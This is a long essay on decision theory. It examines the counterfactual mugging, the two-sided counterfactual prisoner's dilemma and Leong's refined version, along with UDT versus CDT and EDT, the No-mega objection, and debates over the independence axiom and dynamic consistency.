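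All these theorems use the agent's prior probabilities to evaluate self-modification. They show that a UDT agent can approve of itself by its own standard. Someone who thinks you should judge by what you know now doesn't have to accept that standard.

### Whether the theories answer different questions

You might try to reconcile the theories by treating CDT and EDT as theories of which act is best and UDT as a theory of which policy is best. MacAskill takes a similar view of the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

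Demski rejects this compromise in a later essay, *Coherent Care*. Demski argues that an agent is a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set those decisions against each other. One possible test for such a conflict is whether a different way of choosing would leave each of the agent's selves better off by its own standards. Refusing on both sides of the coin fails this test, because each self gets nothing but would have received $9,900 if both had been willing to pay. This holds even if you update on the coin flip, since each self counts only the money it would receive.

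The coin game gives another reason to doubt the compromise. UDT 1.0 and CDT both evaluate a single act, so they can't be answering different questions, one about acts and the other about policies. They still disagree about whether you should hand over the $100, because they disagree about whether the tails case should count once you have heard "heads".

Demski concedes that UDT has a drawback here. CDT and EDT use your beliefs at the time of choice, whereas UDT also needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. One half is the obvious prior for a fair coin, but it is much less obvious which mathematical truths a prior should already include.

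## From this game to the counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posted the counterfactual mugging in March 2009, ten years before Leong and Slepnev came up with the two-sided game. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 after tails. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for the $100 and gives you nothing back. You meet Omega after the toss, and it tells you that the coin landed tails.

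Only the tails-self has a choice to make, so there are two policies to compare:

| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss in the counterfactual mugging, being someone who would pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, being willing to pay on one side of the coin adds the same amount to your average payoff. But in that game, if you see tails and pay, you may still receive $10,000, depending on a prediction you haven't seen. In the mugging, once you see tails, you already know that you will be $100 poorer if you pay and no poorer if you refuse.

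### Why refusing is hard to resist

Nesov admits that giving up the $100 seems absurd once the coin has landed tails, because you gain nothing from it and will never see the $10,000. If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused Omega, and paying would then have been $900 cheaper than refusing. Nesov rules this out by having you first hear of the game after the toss. Omega will also never come back, so you can't pay to earn a reputation.

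Under both CDT and EDT, you should refuse to pay, unless you suspect that you are Omega's simulation and the coin really landed heads. Paying causes you to lose $100, which is why CDT rejects it. Under EDT, paying is evidence that you would have received money if the coin had landed heads, but you already know you won't receive it.

When Leong asked in December 2019 why anyone should pay, he contrasted the mugging with Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, if you take one box as though you had promised to, it turns out that the predictor treated you as someone who had, and you get the million. In the mugging, you do better to act as though you had never promised anything, because it turns out that you hadn't, and you keep your $100. Yudkowsky had told two-boxers that rational agents should win, even if they have to give up a favorite rule of reasoning. Leong pointed out that someone facing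 the mugger can win by not paying.

The temptation to refuse grows as Omega demands more. Leong suggested imagining that Omega wants to cut off your hand, and would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined Omega asking you to murder 15 people, because after heads it might have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence. Another commenter replied that you were more likely to have gone insane than to have met such an Omega, and a third called that reply a dodge. If you would pay $100 only because you can easily spare it, you haven't yet accepted the argument for paying.

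You might also pay because you aren't sure that refusing is right. Suppose you give probability u to the view that the heads case should count. Paying is worth $4,950 on that view and costs $100 on the other, so it has the higher expected value if 4,950u > 100(1 − u), which is true when u is above about 2%. Leong put the threshold at one in 50 and thought this was a great reason to pay in real life. But this argument doesn't help determine which view is correct.

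Another commenter gave the mugging an everyday form. A lottery firm comes to your door with its last two tickets, which cost $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you, and it loses. When Bob asks for his $100 back, most people would probably feel they owed it to him, and one reader pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you have a reason to repay Bob that is missing from the mugging, since you will see him again and want him to keep doing you favors. Bob would also presumably have given you a winning ticket without checking whether you would have repaid him for a losing one, whereas Omega gives you the prize only if you would have paid after losing.

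A card game that Scott Garrabrant prefers is closer to Nesov's problem. You receive a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and you may show it to an opponent. The opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and you lose p² dollars. The opponent does best by being accurate and is good at working out how you play. If you have a low card, you can show it and lose nothing. But if you always show low cards, the opponent will know that a hidden card is high, so you will lose $1 whenever your card is high, which averages 50 cents per game. If you never show your card, the opponent will always say one half, and you will lose 25 cents per game.

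Hiding a low card therefore costs you 25 cents and saves 75 cents for the self who would have had a high card. According to LessWrong's reference page on the *Counterfactual Mugging*, Garrabrant likes this version because Nesov's feels like someone is trying to trick you. In the card game, you create the mugging yourself when you want to keep a secret.

### Deciding as you would have wanted to in advance

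Gary Drescher had already defended giving up money in a similar case. In the book *Good and Real*, Drescher describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs two simulations, and argues that you should leave the $1,000 behind even if the large box is empty. As in the mugging, you give up a small sum for the sake of a large reward you would have received if a random event had gone differently. Drescher also weighs the choice by the coin's original probabilities, and would do so even in ordinary situations. Drescher considers Nesov's version better because it needs only one simulation and Omega tells you the result, which Drescher's agent has to deduce.

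A commenter on Nesov's post gave a more intuitive reason to pay. Imagine the coin landed heads and Omega apologizes for not giving you $10,000, explaining that you refused when it simulated asking you for $100. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before you know the result, this outcome is as likely as the one where Omega asks you for money, so you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks.

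Someone objected that the two meetings are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed. You can wish you had been a payer without having any reason to pay. Drescher, who favors paying, described this gap well when discussing a disposition-based theory. Unless cultivating a disposition binds you, you still need a reason to follow it when the time comes, and it is hard to see why that reason should depend on what you cultivated earlier.

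The fullest answer to Leong's question, apparently by Demski, tries to give the reason. Demski sees decision theory as thinking ahead about how you want your future self to decide. If a way of deciding would make you want to commit to one act in advance but prefer another when the moment comes, that counts against it.

Demski gives the example of a trip to the grocery store. It is reasonable to set out and then turn back when you learn that the store is closed. But it would be strange to plan on going *even if the store is closed* and then turn back for that reason. A CDT agent does something similar in the mugging. Beforehand, it wants its future self to pay if Omega asks. When Omega asks, the agent refuses, although it has learned nothing that its plan didn't already allow for.

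Leong agreed that you should commit yourself to paying in future muggings. The hard case was someone who was already facing a mugging and had never thought about the subject. Leong argued that Demski's reasoning about this case was circular. Demski argued that ruled-out cases should count because people who count them do better on average, but that average already includes the ruled-out cases. If you leave them out, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

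Demski replied that people discussing the mugging are thinking ahead. Nobody has told them that a coin landed tails, and from where they stand, paying is the best policy on average. They also can't consider the tails case alone, because without the heads case the story would just be about a stranger asking for $100. Demski thought the circular argument was Leong's, because it judged a way of deciding from the standpoint of someone who had already dropped the heads case. Leong answered that heads needs to have been possible, but needn't still be possible. Leong added that defining decision theory as advice for your future self builds the conclusion into the definition.

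I think both charges of circularity are fair. Paying is better by the probabilities you had before the toss, and refusing is better by the ones you have afterward, so neither side can prove its standard right without assuming it. Demski's argument applies to anyone who has considered the mugging before meeting it, including you. It has less force for someone Omega takes by surprise. Demski came close to granting this, saying that an agent has to learn how to reason and may refuse a few muggings while it learns, as long as it doesn't refuse forever. Leong replied that this sounds very much like permission to refuse if you only ever face one mugging.

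Slepnev found a way to do without the average. Suppose you can bet on the coin at even odds before the toss, and you bet $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, you lose the bet and collect $10,000 from Omega. If it lands tails, you win $5,050 and pay Omega $100. You make $4,950 either way. Someone who would refuse Omega can't match this. If they bet X dollars on heads, they end up with X or −X, while you can bet X − 5,050 on heads and end up with X + 4,950 or −X + 4,950. (A negative bet on heads is a bet on tails.)

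Leong objected that anyone with time to place a bet also has time to commit to paying. Also, after tails, even with $5,050 in winnings, you would still be $100 better off if you refused. Only someone who is already going to pay can make the sure profit, so the bet can't give them their reason to pay. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma has the advantage that someone who always pays makes a sure profit without needing any warning beforehand.

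### Who receives the gain

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of problem in which it can be better not to update. The person choosing gains in "all-upside" cases, while in "mixed-upside" cases the gains go to other possible selves that the person no longer believes to be real.

Demski's all-upside example is Agent Simulates Predictor, which Drescher distilled in 2010 from earlier discussions. A powerful agent faces Newcomb's boxes, but the predictor is so simple that the agent can calculate its prediction before choosing. An agent that relies on this calculation treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes. Even a simple predictor can foresee this, so the agent gets only $1,000. An agent that ignores the calculation and takes one box gets $1 million. According to LessWrong's reference page, Newcomb's original problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are also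 all-upside, while the mugging is mixed-upside.

The value of paying in a mixed-upside case depends on the probabilities you started with. If the coin lands heads with probability c, the expected value of paying the mugger, calculated before the flip, is 10,000c − 100(1 − c) dollars, which is positive only if c is above 1/101. A comment under Demski's post gives the example of paying $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world that was always incredibly unlikely. This is a bad deal unless the chance of that world was at least about one in 100,000.

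One commenter thought that the gains go to a different possible self in both kinds of case. In the mugging, though, you exist whatever you do, while in Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of you looking at this particular prediction might never have existed if you had chosen differently. Demski agreed, and restated the distinction as whether ruling out some possible worlds by your choice is sure to be an improvement, as in an all-upside case, or is a gamble, as in a mixed-upside case.

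The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma can be either kind, depending on what you compare. If you judge your two answers together, always paying earns $9,900 more than always refusing, however the coin lands and however biased it is, so this comparison is all-upside. But if you consider one answer at a time, being willing to pay after tails costs the tails-self $100 and earns the heads-self $10,000, just as in the mugging.

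Demski points out that a decision theory can do well in all-upside cases without paying the mugger, as asymptotic decision theory did. A commenter called studying such theories a waste of time, arguing that an agent that may face the mugging tomorrow would increase its ordinary expected utility by turning itself into a payer today, if offered the chance. An AI would therefore soon abandon any theory under which it wouldn't pay. This argument may hold for muggings the agent can foresee, but it doesn't answer Leong's question about a surprise mugging.

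### Leong's argument from the coin game

Leong was quite skeptical about paying the mugger before discovering the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The argument that changed Leong's mind has five steps:

1. Suppose you should consider only the possibilities that are consistent with what you know.
2. In the coin game, you will then refuse after heads, because tails no longer counts, and refuse after tails, because heads no longer counts.
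3. You therefore get nothing, when you would have received $9,900 by being willing to pay after either result. This is true whichever way the coin lands.
4. A principle that leaves you worse off whichever way the coin lands can't be right.
5. The main objection to paying the mugger depends on this principle, so the objection fails.

Whether you look only at the heads column of the table or only at the tails column, people who always pay have more money, so this argument, unlike Demski's, doesn't average over anything. If the argument works, it removes the strongest reason for ignoring the $4,950, but it doesn't prove that you should pay the mugger.

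The second step also assumes, as Leong granted, that your answers to heads and tails are independent. If they are linked, you can ignore what would have happened to the tails-self and still pay because it benefits you.

If the answers are independent, though, the fourth step is harder to defend. A heads-self who refuses saves $100 and loses nothing by it. It goes without the $10,000 because the tails-self would also have refused, and it can't change that. By following the principle, each self makes the best choice for itself, but the two choices together are bad for both. Strangers who both confess in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma are in the same position, and many people accept that result without concluding that the strangers reasoned badly.

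Leong could answer that the heads-self and the tails-self are one agent rather than strangers. They share one way of deciding, and we can fairly expect it to serve that agent. I find this persuasive, but sharing a way of deciding also links their answers, which gives the heads-self its own reason to pay.

The last step has a different problem, because someone who gives up the general principle can fall back on a narrower one, that a ruled-out case matters only if it affects what happens to you. In the coin game, what you would have done after the other result determines whether Omega gives you $10,000. In the mugging, nothing that would have happened after heads affects you after tails. There is a principle behind this exception, although Leong dismissed a similar one as an unprincipled workaround. If a bank has confused your credit record with a stranger's, you have good reason to care whether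 the stranger repays their loans, but you needn't care how rich the stranger is.

### Paying in one game and refusing in the other

The commenter who later compared the coin to the color of a wall first gave a similar reply. Your two answers are linked in the coin game, so you can pay for your own benefit, but in the mugging the only reason to pay is your counterfactual self's gain. You can therefore consistently pay in the coin game and refuse the mugger.

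Leong agreed that paying in the coin game doesn't necessarily commit you to paying in the mugging, but maintained that the game is still a counterexample to the principle of ignoring ruled-out cases. Leong also held that the argument for paying the mugger is much stronger without that principle.

Leong's later concession about matching answers weakens this defense. If you know your answers will match, you can follow the principle and still collect $9,900, so the game can be a counterexample only for people whose answers aren't closely linked.

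Leong still held the broader view in 2026. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* compares refusing to pay to pressing a button that saves you a trivial sum but destroys a lot of value in the other case. If you don't care about the other case, you press the button. You would also have pressed it if the coin had landed the other way, so you end up worse off whatever happens. When a critic refused to pay because the other self doesn't exist, Leong replied that the scenario's wording was aimed at exactly this view, which was why it differed from the mugging.

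Leong is right that the two problems differ, which limits what we can conclude from the button. In the coin game, each self has a button that can hurt the other. In the mugging, only the tails-self has one, so it can refuse to pay without risking that another self's refusal will cost it money.

Leong mentioned blackmail as a second counterexample to the principle. If blackmailers can predict that you won't pay, they may leave you alone. But once a threat has arrived, that possibility is gone, and if you consider only what remains, you may do better to pay. Many who write about these problems think you should refuse anyway, but Schwarz lists blackmail among the cases where FDT "gives insane recommendations". Someone who agrees with Schwarz will think it right to pay the blackmailer, so the example won't help persuade them to pay Omega.

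### Shrinking the payer's own reward

You can turn the coin game into Nesov's counterfactual mugging by changing one number. Suppose that after tails, Omega gives you X dollars instead of $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. The heads-self can still receive $10,000, and Omega still asks for $100 after either result. When X is zero, the tails-self is in the same position as in the mugging. Omega still asks the heads-self for $100, but that payment can no longer benefit anyone.

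With h and t again standing for your answers to heads and tails (1 for paying, 0 for refusing), your average payoff before the toss is

½(−100t + Xh) + ½(−100h + 10,000t) = 4,950t + (½X − 50)h

Changing X has no effect on the term for t, so being willing to pay after tails is always worth $4,950 in advance.

The tails-self's own reason to pay changes. As before, p − q is how much more likely your other self is to pay if you pay than if you refuse. If Omega is a perfect predictor, paying gains you (p − q)X − 100 dollars. The table shows this gain for p − q = 1, when the two answers are certain to match, and for p − q = 0.5.

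| Your possible reward after tails (X) | Value of paying, judged before the toss | Your gain from paying after tails, if p − q = 1 | Your gain from paying after tails, if p − q = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,950 | $9,900 | $4,900 |
| $1,000 | $4,950 | $900 | $400 |
| $200 | $4,950 | $100 | $0 |
| $100 | $4,950 | $0 | −$50 |
| $50 | $4,950 | −$50 | −$75 |
| $0 | $4,950 | −$100 | −$100 |

If X is under $100, even a perfect link gives the tails-self no self-interested reason to pay. The link would probably not hold anyway. Because ½X − 50 is then negative, the best policy in advance is to pay after tails and refuse after heads, so anyone who thought through both results of the coin flip would have a reason to answer them differently.

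The game also stops being a prisoner's dilemma once X falls to $100. The tails-self gets X − 100 if both selves would pay and nothing if both would refuse, so when X is below $100, it does worse if they cooperate. Always paying then no longer beats always refusing on both sides of the coin, and Leong's third step fails. The remaining argument for paying after tails relies on the average over both results, and Leong called that argument circular when Demski made it.

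If you count only the money you might receive, it makes sense to pay $100 when X is a sure $101 and refuse when it is $99. A defender of paying might still find this arbitrary, since the heads-self stands to gain $10,000 in both cases. An updateless agent pays whatever X is, for the same reason each time. That reason already applies in Nesov's problem, so the agent doesn't need the coin game to discover it.

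### A being that rewards refusal

Slepnev knew of no case in which an agent who doesn't care about counterfactual selves is certain to get more. A possible example had long been in the comments on Nesov's post. In the "counterfactual anti-mugging", you make no choice. A being called No-mega describes the mugging to you and predicts what you would have done if you had never met No-mega and Omega had asked you for $100. No-mega gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

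Whether this refutes Slepnev depends on what the payer expected. A payer who has never heard of No-mega gets nothing, while a refuser is certain of $10,000. But if an updateless agent had known that it would meet No-mega and not Omega, its best policy would have been to refuse, and it would have got the $10,000 too. One commenter similarly said that they would lose only if No-mega predicted what they would do if they didn't know about No-mega, but this is exactly what No-mega predicts. Slepnev's claim is therefore false of agents who meet No-mega by surprise. Defenders of paying can't easily exclude surprises, since Omega's appearance in the mugging is supposed to be one.

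The comment then describes a magic box. With probability p, No-mega comes out of it, and otherwise Omega comes out and plays the mugging. Before you open the box, you can commit to paying or refusing. Committing to pay is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars, and committing to refuse is worth 10,000p. Paying is therefore better if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 33%. A reader calculated 9/29, or about 31%, because they set Omega's price at a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.

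The box still matters to an updateless agent after it opens. Suppose Omega comes out and asks for $100. This rules out No-mega, just as seeing tails rules out heads. The argument for paying requires you to keep counting heads anyway, so you have to keep counting No-mega too, and if p was above 33% you should refuse.

Some readers replied by inventing another being, which gives $10,000 to people who would have paid. If this being was as likely to appear as No-mega, their rewards cancel out, and paying is better because Omega's offer is worth $4,950 on average to people who pay. But if Omega and No-mega were equally likely and no other being could have appeared, refusing was worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475. Without updating, your answer to Omega depends on how likely you thought each being was before any of them appeared. If you update, none of this matters, because neither No-mega nor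 the heads case can affect what you get.

No-mega could also reward people who would refuse in the two-sided game. So the $9,900 is certain only if you know the game's rules and nobody else is paying you for what you would have done in it.

### How much weight verdicts about cases can bear

One reader of Nesov's post felt that No-mega was cheating, but had no formal way to distinguish it from a legitimate problem. Much of the debate rests on reactions like this. Some people find it absurd to hand over $100 for nothing, and others to follow a rule that leaves you with nothing whichever way the coin lands. When a commenter on Leong's *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* mentioned people who bite the bullet in the mugging, a reply raised the good question of which option counts as biting the bullet.

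One writer on method argues that such verdicts can't directly support a decision theory. Judging that you should pay means judging that you have decisive reasons to pay, so the judgment adds no support beyond those reasons. A strong reaction can help you discover a reason you haven't yet put into words. But if you have looked hard for one and found nothing, the writer doubts that the reaction is good evidence that it exists.

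On this view, you should set aside how absurd it feels to pay the mugger and examine the reasons. The reason to refuse is that, given how the coin landed, your payment won't benefit you or anyone else. The reason to pay is that you shouldn't abandon a plan merely because you learn something the plan already allowed for. Each reason is plausible whether or not you already accept the verdict it supports.

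Leong's argument does fairly well by this standard because it identifies a problem with always refusing, which is that you get less money whichever way the coin lands. But the same writer also distrusts arguments that criticize a preference for the pattern of choices it produces across several hypothetical situations, because they don't explain what is wrong with the preference in any one of those situations. Leong's argument has this form. Applied to a tails-self facing the mugger, it shows that in a different game, two refusals would have left each refuser $9,900 worse off. The tails-self can accept this and still ask what paying its own $100 would achieve.

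Many philosophers are more willing to trust verdicts about cases. They adjust their principles to fit their firmest verdicts and their verdicts to fit their firmest principles. Someone who works this way may feel sure that they should pay in the coin game and refuse the mugger. They can keep both verdicts if they count only their own money and believe that their answers to heads and tails are linked. But they then have to accept that they should stop paying by the time X shrinks to $100.

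## Whether possibilities already ruled out should count

Leong used the refined game to challenge decision-theoretic consequentialism. Economists and philosophers were debating this principle by the 1980s, mostly using lotteries without a predictor. These lotteries make it easier to see what the principle requires than Omega's games do.

### A lottery in two stages

Suppose you draw one ticket from a bag of 100. If it is one of the 89 blue tickets, you receive a fixed prize and the lottery ends. If it is one of the 11 red tickets, you choose between €1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of €5 million.

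Suppose you draw a red ticket. Under decision-theoretic consequentialism, your choice should depend only on what can still happen. You can no longer win the blue prize, so your choice should be the same whether that prize was €1 million or nothing.

Dynamic consistency is a separate requirement that you do after the draw whatever you planned before it. You can meet this requirement and still care about the blue prize, as long as your plan took it into account. You can also follow consequentialism without being dynamically consistent, for example by planning to gamble and then taking the certain million once you see a red ticket.

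The independence axiom is about how you rank whole gambles before anything happens. If you prefer gamble A to gamble B, you must also prefer some chance of A, and otherwise C, to the same chance of B, and otherwise C. This must hold whatever C is. In symbols, for every C and every probability p between 0 and 1,

A ≻ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C

Here A ≻ B means that you prefer A to B, and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives you A with probability p and C otherwise. Independence is one of the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory. If your preferences satisfy all the axioms, you choose as if you had given each outcome a number, its utility, and were picking the gamble with the highest average utility.

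In the lottery, p is 11% and C is the blue prize. The table shows what each plan amounts to before the draw.

| Blue prize | Plan to take the certain million | Plan to gamble |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €1 million for certain | 89% chance of €1 million, 10% chance of €5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Nothing | 11% chance of €1 million | 10% chance of €5 million |

Most people prefer the certain million in the first row and the gamble in the second. This pattern is the Allais paradox, which economists have known about since 1953. These preferences violate independence because the two rows differ only in the blue prize, which is the same for both plans within a row.

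### How Hammond reached independence

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, argued that consequentialism commits you to independence. Hammond used "consequentialism" broadly, to mean that your behavior should depend only on the available consequences and not on how a decision tree arranges them. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, split the argument into narrower assumptions, including consequentialism, dynamic consistency and "reduction", which requires you to value a plan exactly as you value the one-stage gamble it amounts to.

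Leaving ties aside, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose you would take the certain million after a red ticket when the blue prize is €1 million.
2. By consequentialism, you would also take it when the blue prize is nothing, because the same things can still happen after a red ticket.
3. By dynamic consistency, you planned to take it in both cases.
4. By reduction, you prefer the left-hand gamble to the right-hand one in both rows of the table.

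The same steps work for any amounts and probabilities, which gives you independence in general.

People who violate independence can also lose money. Suppose the blue prize is nothing and you hold the plan to take the certain million. You prefer the plan to gamble, so you pay a small fee to switch. Then you draw a red ticket. Now that you can have the million for certain, you no longer want to risk it, so you pay another fee to switch back. You have paid two fees to end up with the plan you started with. Economists call this a money pump.

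The pump works only if you abandon your plan when you see the red ticket. You can therefore violate independence and still escape it by keeping to your plan, but only if you let the blue prize you can no longer win influence what you do.

### The mother's coin

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the second step of the argument. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. Independence forbids this preference, because if the two outcomes are equally good, a coin toss between them can be no better than either.

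Suppose the daughter wins the toss. The son can point out that his mother preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, and ask her to toss again. If only what can still happen matters, he has a good case, and he could repeat it each time he lost. His mother can answer that he has already had his chance.

Machina thought that a risk you have borne is used up but still relevant. The son's lost chance helps explain why his sister should now get the treat.

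Bradley and Stefánsson calculate that if the mother tosses again only when her son loses, he has a three-quarters chance of getting the treat and his sister a one-quarter chance. By giving in to him, the mother would make the original toss unfair.

They also describe a way to keep consequentialism, which is to count "she gets the treat after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "she gets the treat". The mother then has a reason to keep to the result, because she can't bring about the fair outcome otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley similarly says of the Allais paradox that getting nothing is more disappointing if you turned down a certain million, so it is a different outcome from getting nothing when you probably would have got nothing anyway.

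Ihor Kendiukhov, whose post *On The Independence Axiom* prompted Leong's refined game, objects that this makes independence impossible to violate. If you can put any part of the history into the outcome, you can make any pattern of choices fit the axiom, so the axiom can no longer guide anyone's choices.

Machina's idea offers little help to someone facing Omega in the refined game. The mother cares about fairness, and her son benefited from having a chance even though he lost. A player who cares only about money has no such reason to consider the result that didn't occur.

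It fits the counterfactual mugging better. Before the toss, someone who would pay has a 50% chance of $10,000, while someone who would refuse has no chance of it. After tails, a payer could say that the $100 paid for the chance they had. This will appeal only to people who value having had a chance even though they didn't win.

### Keeping to a plan because it was the plan

Edward McClennen defended another way to give up consequentialism in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A "resolute" chooser compares whole plans at the start, adopts the best one and carries it out because it was the plan. In the ticket lottery, a resolute chooser who planned to gamble will gamble after drawing a red ticket, even if they would have taken the certain million if offered the same choice outright. In the money pump, they turn down the second trade, so they can't be made to pay two fees.

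The paper *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* counts both McClennen and Machina as advocates of resolute choice. But the mother has a reason beyond her plan to keep to the coin's result, because breaking the plan would be unfair to her daughter.

A "sophisticated" chooser instead predicts what they will want later and plans around it. Kendiukhov first wrote that this also protects them from money pumps. Thornley pointed out that sophisticated choosers who violate independence may still pay for something they could have kept for free, and Kendiukhov corrected the post.

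The difference would matter to someone who knew about the refined game before the coin toss. A sophisticated follower of CDT would foresee that they would refuse to pay Omega and lose $1 million, so they would pay up to $999,999 for a device that forced them to hand over the dollar. A resolute chooser would plan to pay Omega and then do so without the device.

Thornley also raises a dilemma from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. A resolute chooser may still prefer something else when the time comes to carry out the plan, and it seems irrational to act against your own preferences. Alternatively, they may have changed their preferences to match the plan, but then they are no longer defending the preferences they began with. Kendiukhov replies that some people's preferences are about the whole course of events, so they have nothing to override or change later.

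Even if this reply works, resolute choice can't explain why you should pay in Leong's game. Omega tells you the rules only after it has flipped the coin and sealed its prediction, so you have no earlier plan to keep. A commenter on Kendiukhov's post made a related objection, that resolute choice needs a special moment at which you fix your strategy. UDT avoids this by having you follow the plan your earlier probabilities would have favored, whether or not you ever made it. But a defender of UDT then has to explain why you should follow a plan you never made.

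### Garrabrant's claim and Kendiukhov's post

In a December 2022 forum comment, Scott Garrabrant called expected utility maximization a mistake. As far as Garrabrant knew, every argument for it assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". Garrabrant thought that von Neumann had overlooked this assumption, and that the people who discovered updateless reasoning should have noticed that it undermined utility theory.

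Kendiukhov took up the claim in *On The Independence Axiom* (8 March 2026), which compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to derive that postulate from the others before János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky found consistent geometries without it. Kendiukhov argues that independence is likewise optional. Hammond showed that anyone who accepts both consequentialism and dynamic consistency must accept independence, but dynamic consistency alone is enough to protect against money pumps.

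Garrabrant's description fits Hammond's argument well, because its second step requires you to ignore the blue prize once you have drawn a red ticket. But rejecting an argument for independence doesn't show that independence is false. One of Kendiukhov's readers pointed out that an agent that chooses its policy by expected utility still obeys independence when it ranks policies.

UDT is an example. In the refined game, with h and t equal to 1 for paying and 0 for refusing, the average payoff before the toss is

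499,999.5h + 499,999.5t − 1,000,000

An updateless agent maximizes this in the ordinary way. Kendiukhov writes that for such an agent, the value of an act after heads depends on what it would do after tails. This can be true, but it isn't in this game or the original one.

Wei Dai commented that the link between the two subjects is older than Garrabrant's claim. UDT grew partly out of a 2009 discussion of whether uncertainty about your own place in the world obeys independence. Dai argued that it doesn't, and Nesov extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty. Dai wrote up UDT two months later but still used expected utility, partly as a placeholder.

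Kendiukhov's main example of a sensible agent that violates independence is one that maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Several readers doubted that this agent does violate independence. One added that showing the agent keeps to its plan isn't enough, because an expected utility maximizer does that too. An argument against consequentialism needs a case where an agent would go wrong by considering only what can still happen.

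Leong also doubted the example about wealth, and in the same comment thread offered the refined game as a concrete challenge to independence. Kendiukhov replied that the game mainly challenges CDT and so falls in "Newcomb-problem territory".

### What the refined game tests

Kendiukhov's answer is largely right. After the coin lands heads, Omega may still harm you. Whether it does depends on a prediction in a sealed envelope, and you don't know what the prediction is.

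Hammond's decision trees can represent this. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026), a forum summary that Hammond approved, says their branch points can be choices, chance events with known probabilities, or uncertain states. The contents of the envelope can be an uncertain state. A consequentialist who hears "heads" should disregard what Omega would have done to the tails-self, but has good reason to consider what is in the envelope.

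Someone who sees heads may give no weight to how their tails-self would have fared. They will still pay Omega if they are sure they would have answered the same way after tails and think this link between the two answers should guide their choice.

Kendiukhov separates two questions that help explain this. The first is how to rank the prospects that your acts lead to, which is what the Allais paradox, the mother's coin and independence are about. The second is how to work out which prospect each act leads to, which is what CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about. In Leong's game, everyone agrees that losing $1 is better than losing $1 million, but people disagree about whether paying leads to the smaller loss.

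Whether you lose the $1 million therefore depends on whether you think the tails case should count after you hear "heads", and on what you think varies with your answer when you compare paying with refusing. The table assumes that Omega predicts perfectly and that you would have reasoned the same way after tails.

| What you take to vary with your answer after heads | You ignore the tails case | You count the tails case |
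|---|---|---|
| None of Omega's predictions | You refuse and lose $1 million | You refuse and lose $1 million |
| Only what Omega would have predicted about this answer if the coin had landed tails | You refuse and lose $1 million | You pay and lose $1 |
| Your answer after tails as well | You pay and lose $1 | You pay and lose $1 |

The first row describes CDT if you are sure you aren't a simulation. Your payment can't cause a prediction that Omega has already made, or would already have made if the coin had landed tails. Giving up consequentialism therefore doesn't help a follower of CDT who decides only after Omega asks. They lose $1 million even if they care as much about the tails-self's money as about their own.

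Leong's argument applies to the second row. Someone in this position accepts that Omega's prediction of an answer varies with that answer, but treats their answers to heads and tails as separate. They lose $1 million if they also ignore the tails case, but if they count it, they pay and lose only $1. The $1 million loss comes from both ignoring the tails case and treating the answers as separate, so changing either view would avoid it. The refined game doesn't refute decision-theoretic consequentialism, because people can hold the principle and still do well.

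The game doesn't refute independence either. Someone who refuses Omega prefers more money to less, which doesn't violate the axiom. But the game shows that someone can satisfy independence throughout and still be dynamically inconsistent. In an ordinary lottery, an expected utility maximizer who updates will keep to their plan. In Omega's game, a follower of CDT who could make a binding plan before the toss would plan to pay, but without the binding they would later refuse. The difference arises because what happens after one result depends on Omega's prediction of what they would do after the other. The counterfactual mugging had already shown this in 2009.

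### What a defender of CDT can say

A defender of CDT can reply, as in the original game, that someone who refused and lost $1 million would have lost another dollar by paying.

One of Kendiukhov's readers gave a general argument for consequentialism that also supports refusing. If you violate consequentialism, you pass over an option that you could still take and would like better. Falling for a money pump is bad for the same reason, so the reader found it strange to give up consequentialism to guard against money pumps.

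In the refined game, a follower of CDT can object that everyone who pays gives up $1 they could have kept. That is true if you hold the prediction fixed and look at one self at a time. But a person who would refuse after either result ends up $999,999 poorer than a person who would pay after either. So you can't use this objection to defend CDT without first deciding whether to compare single acts or policies that cover both results.

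A reader of *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* asked whether anyone could prove that UDT always does at least as well as CDT. Someone replied that the question has no answer until you say which problems count, and the reader agreed. This dependence on the choice of problems helps defenders of CDT, since a being like No-mega can reward people for refusing.

For people who already accept that CDT loses to Omega, the refined version gives no new reason to think that paying would have helped after heads. But it removes a consolation they have in the mugging, where someone who refuses after tails is $100 richer than someone who pays. In the refined game, a follower of CDT can't claim that refusers do better on either side of the coin.

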